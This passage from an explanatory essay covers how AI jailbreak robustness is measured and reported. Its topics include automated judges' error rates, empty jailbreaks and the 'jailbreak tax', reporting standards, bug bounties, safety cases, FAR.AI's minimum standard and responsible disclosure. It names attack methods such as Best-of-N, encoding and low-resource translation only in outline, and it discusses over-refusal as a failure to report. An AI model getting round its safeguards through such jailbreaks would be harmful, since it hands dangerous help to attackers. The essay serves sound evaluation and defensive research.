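If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge flags all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured rate is about 6%, and about five in six reported jailbreaks are false alarms.

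In principle, testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them to estimate the model's true failure rate. But if the judge flagged 5% of harmless answers and testers thought it flagged 4%, they would estimate a failure rate of 2% when the true rate was 1%. If they thought it flagged 6%, their estimate would be slightly below zero. For a model that rarely fails, there is no good substitute for having people read the flagged answers.

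Repeated tries make false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose testers send each request 50 times and count the model as failing on that request if the judge flags any answer as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would seem to fail on about 92% of requests.

A false alarm rate of around 5% is realistic even for a good automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) tested six judges on 730 answers that people had already labelled. The best was JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. StrongREJECT, a judge from 2024, came second,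 with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement.

JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the jailbreaks it reported weren't real. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 attacks as successful where people counted 73, and that only 55 attacks were in both groups. A judge can therefore get the total roughly right while being wrong about which attacks worked.

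Mu's data are all in English and come from older models, the newest of which is GPT-4o mini. JADES's inventors also built one of the two sets. But JADES did just as well on the other, which the inventors of a rival judge built, so its lead is probably real.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under attack and found that four automated judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so most refusals and other easy cases were missing. The result therefore applies to doubtful answers and doesn't show how often the judges are right overall.

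Those doubtful answers can still affect which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in the study, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Best-of-N tries each request up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so Franco's rule that four out of five judges must agree offers less protection than it seems to.

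The definition of success determines which kind of judge error matters most. A few false alarms will rarely lift an attack over FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, so missed successes are the bigger danger there. Timm and colleagues couldn't measure how many successes their judge missed on the strongest models. They had people label 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbreaks, and the judge had missed all five. On a second look, without knowing the earlier verdicts, reviewers decided that none of the five counted. That left no real jailbreaks on which to test the judge. The changed verdicts also suggest that people struggle to judge the hardest cases too.

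### Jailbreaks that yield nothing useful

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that was said to work on GPT-4 43% of the time just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They built StrongREJECT to give such answers a low score:

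$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing it is.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and several older judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The crudest judge, which only searched for typical refusal phrases, overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated as stronger tended to be the ones people rated as weaker. The two versions of StrongREJECT had correlations of 0.85 and 0.90.

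The researchers also ran 37 jailbreaks on a model with its refusal training removed. Since that model would answer anything, any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make this model's answers worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely by using questions with known answers. They taught or instructed Llama models to refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. If a model normally gets a share $B$ of the questions right, and gets a share $J$ of its non-refused answers right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

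$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

For some attacks on maths questions the tax reached 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking cost the model very little.

Jailbroken models lose less accuracy as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6, with as much time to think as possible, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and weaker models often couldn't decode it. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the automated attack that UK AISI used on Anthropic's classifiers, probably because that attack adds text that confuses the classifier without changing the question.

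Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks ruined a model's answers, so their finding is more credible than the opposite result would have been. But their main tests used multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, the average loss was 40%. This loss might still give a developer some protection on long tasks, but relying on it for questions and answers would be unwise.

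### What to put in a claim

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has no clear meaning until the testers specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, and the conditions the attacker works under. A reader who wants to rely on the result needs a little more information, and the table pairs each piece with a mistake people can make without it.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
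|---|---|
| Exact version, settings and filters | Applying a result for the public product to a copy sold without filters |
| Harms covered | Assuming that strong protection against biological weapons extends to explosives or scams |
| Attackers' access, skill and budget | Treating the failure of amateurs as evidence about experts |
| Whether the attacks adapted | Mistaking resistance to known attacks for resistance to new ones |
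| How the testers judged success, and the judge's error rates | Counting false alarms as jailbreaks, or missing real ones |
| Over-refusal on the same system | Praising a model that resists attacks by refusing almost everything |
| Who tested and who paid | Overlooking someone's reason to choose easy attacks or hide bad results |
| An expiry date | Relying on a result after the model, its filters or the attacks have changed |

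The over-refusal figure has to come from the same system as the robustness figure. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers in early 2025 came from different systems. The two figures also need equal prominence. Scale Labs ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by risk score alone, with over-refusal in brackets, so a model that refused everything would come first.

Developers sell the same model in several forms, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major form separately. FAR.AI's technical report is a good example of the detail needed, as it gives the week each model was tested, the reasoning setting and the maximum answer length.

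A test can be useful even if the developer paid for it. Outsiders often need the developer's help to test a system thoroughly, and somebody has to pay experts for their time. It matters more whether the developer could choose the attacks or stop the testers from publishing. If it could, readers may be seeing only the tests that went well for the developer.

A claim of robustness should have an expiry date, because people keep quoting old results long after the product has changed. Six months might be reasonable for a system that changes slowly. The claim should lapse sooner if the developer replaces a filter or somebody publishes a working attack.

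### Bounties, break times and prices

Bug bounties attract people with varied skills and give them a reason to try. Organisers tend to report messages or hours, but the number of capable people who made a serious attempt would be more useful. If 20 experts each spend a week on a model and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such experts who could break it in a week is 14%, no matter how many messages they sent.

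When experts break a system, they show that it can be broken, but the time a single break took is a very rough estimate of the average time needed. If breaks happen at random at a constant average rate, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Several teams working separately would narrow that range a lot, which is a good reason for governments to pay for more than one.

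A price is easier to compare, but it depends on assumptions about the attacker. FAR.AI's typical price for breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro in one domain rises from $393 to about $3,300 if the attacker doesn't first test each jailbreak on a few requests. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption FAR.AI tried, so its ranking is more trustworthy than its prices.

### Safety cases

None of these measurements shows whether a system is safe enough to release. For that, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model couldn't help cause serious harm even without safeguards. In the other, the model could, so the developer has to show that its safeguards held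 up well enough against a red team. Since a criminal might try much harder than the red team, the paper recommends giving the red team extra advantages. It also notes that researchers can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but don't yet know how to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) feeds an imaginary developer's red-team results into a model of how much an AI assistant would help people who want to cause harm, and estimates how often they would succeed. It then simulates what would happen if somebody found a universal jailbreak after launch. The developer gives itself a month to respond by improving the safeguards or, if the risk stays high, restricting access. A month may be enough if a novice needs several months of help, but not if someone could do serious damage in a few days.

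A simple calculation shows why the response time matters. Suppose 50 people a year seek help with a terrible project, each has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, and one in ten of those who do would carry the project out. The expected number of disasters is

$$50 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

a year, or one a decade. Now suppose a universal jailbreak becomes public and raises the 2% to 90% for one month. About four people would try that month, and the expected number of disasters from that month alone would be nearly 0.4. The developer's speed in fixing the problem then matters more than how rarely people got through before.

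A serious weakness of safety cases is that nobody knows whether the right number is 50 people or 5, and the developer, who wants to release the model, usually writes the argument. But a safety case at least sets out its assumptions, so outsiders can challenge them one by one. For instance, a developer that had counted on jailbreaks making its model much less capable would have to revise its argument after Zhu and colleagues' results.

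### Why nobody can offer a proof

A formal guarantee against harmful answers would be better evidence than any of this. A mathematical proof rules out every attack of a specified kind, including those nobody has thought of, which no number of failed attacks can do. But nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Testers rely on people or other models to recognise one, and a proof about what an automated judge would accept doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

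Developers could more plausibly prove things about the software around the model, such as that no text reaches the user until a filter has checked it. Such a proof would have ruled out the error in Anthropic's first bounty that let text through after the filter had flagged it. It wouldn't show that the filter recognises harmful text.

### Minimum standards and government guidance

FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 listed techniques can reliably get practical help from it with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it. FAR.AI set the standard at a level that several developers already reach with publicly described defences, so a company that falls short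 can't easily argue that it is unrealistic.

Failing FAR.AI's standard is much more informative than passing it. The standard excludes attacks that adapt to the model, which FAR.AI plans to cover in later versions. Passing also depends on how "reliably" is defined. In FAR.AI's tests, an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in every domain wouldn't have counted as a universal jailbreak. The standard also doesn't limit how often a model can refuse harmless requests. FAR.AI had earlier reported weaknesses to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models resisted every attack. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it may partly explain why their models did so well.

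In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be a sensible way to exclude the weakest products, as long as officials didn't treat a pass as proof that a system was secure.

British guidance covers more ground but sets no pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers take five steps:

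1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they have in mind.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence, with outsiders either gathering or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

A developer that followed these steps would produce most of the information a good claim needs. But the guidance is voluntary and the developer makes the final decision itself, so two companies could follow all five steps with the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers developers a voluntary template for their safety policies, with sections on how well safeguards work, independent assessors and updates to published reports.

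GovAI concludes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It wants developers to use shared tests, report how often safeguards block harmless prompts and how easily attackers get through, and strengthen the safeguards as models become more capable. It also points out that current evaluations focus on the model and mostly neglect access controls and monitoring after release. This gap matters because a developer might reasonably rely on account bans to stop an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, and hardly anyone outside the company can check whether those bans work.

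### Publishing evidence without publishing attacks

The best evidence that a jailbreak works is the jailbreak itself, but publishing it would also give it to attackers. As a compromise, FAR.AI publishes the results and the general types of technique, but redacts details of the successful attacks. It sent the full report to the leading developers first, and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. It has also held some attacks back, which makes it harder for developers to train specifically for its next test. Most readers, though, have to trust FAR.AI about what the redacted parts contain.

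Testers can still publish the number of attackers, the hours they worked, the failures, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, which would help readers far more than they would help criminals. Testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their prompts before the test, so that an auditor who later saw the prompts in private could confirm that nobody had changed them.

Another approach is to use questions whose answers are safe to publish. Souly and colleagues chose forbidden questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. Nikolić and colleagues reworded school maths problems to be about bombs, so a model may refuse them even though the answers are harmless. Other researchers can check such tests completely. But a filter trained to recognise biological weapons may never react to arithmetic, so researchers learn little from such a test about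 the safeguards that matter most.

When testers find a working attack on a closed product, they can tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish. With an open model, delaying publication only gives the companies that use the model time to add their own filters.

Safeguards can also hinder the people testing them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful material for judging often got the researchers' accounts suspended. Developers could solve this by giving outside testers accounts exempt from suspension, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for UK AISI. But if only a few government teams and paid partners have such accounts, developers still choose who checks their claims.

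### A vague claim made testable

A typical launch announcement might include a sentence like "Our new model is extremely resistant to jailbreaks." Nobody could show that this was false, because it leaves out the attacker, the harm and the standard of success. A testable version, for an invented model and an invented test, could read as follows:

> From 2 to 27 November 2026, 40 professional red-teamers tried to jailbreak Example 2.3 through its public interface, with its standard filters on and reasoning set to high. Each spent 50 hours and up to $5,000 in usage fees, could adapt attacks to the model's replies, and kept access after setting off alarms. None found a method that got detailed, correct answers to at least 30 of 60 questions about making biological weapons. Two biologists checked every answer that the automatic judge flagged, and 500 that it didn't. The same system refused 0.3%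 of 20,000 harmless biology questions. The developer funded the test, but an outside laboratory chose the attackers and was free to publish any result. This claim expires on 27 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters, or if a working method becomes public.

This claim is much narrower and doesn't cover hacking, months of automated attacks or a version without filters. Even for biology, 40 failures only support an upper bound of about 7% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in 50 hours. But another laboratory could check the claim with 40 new attackers. If seven of them succeeded, the developer would struggle to defend it, because a true rate of 7% would produce seven or more successes less than 3% of the time.
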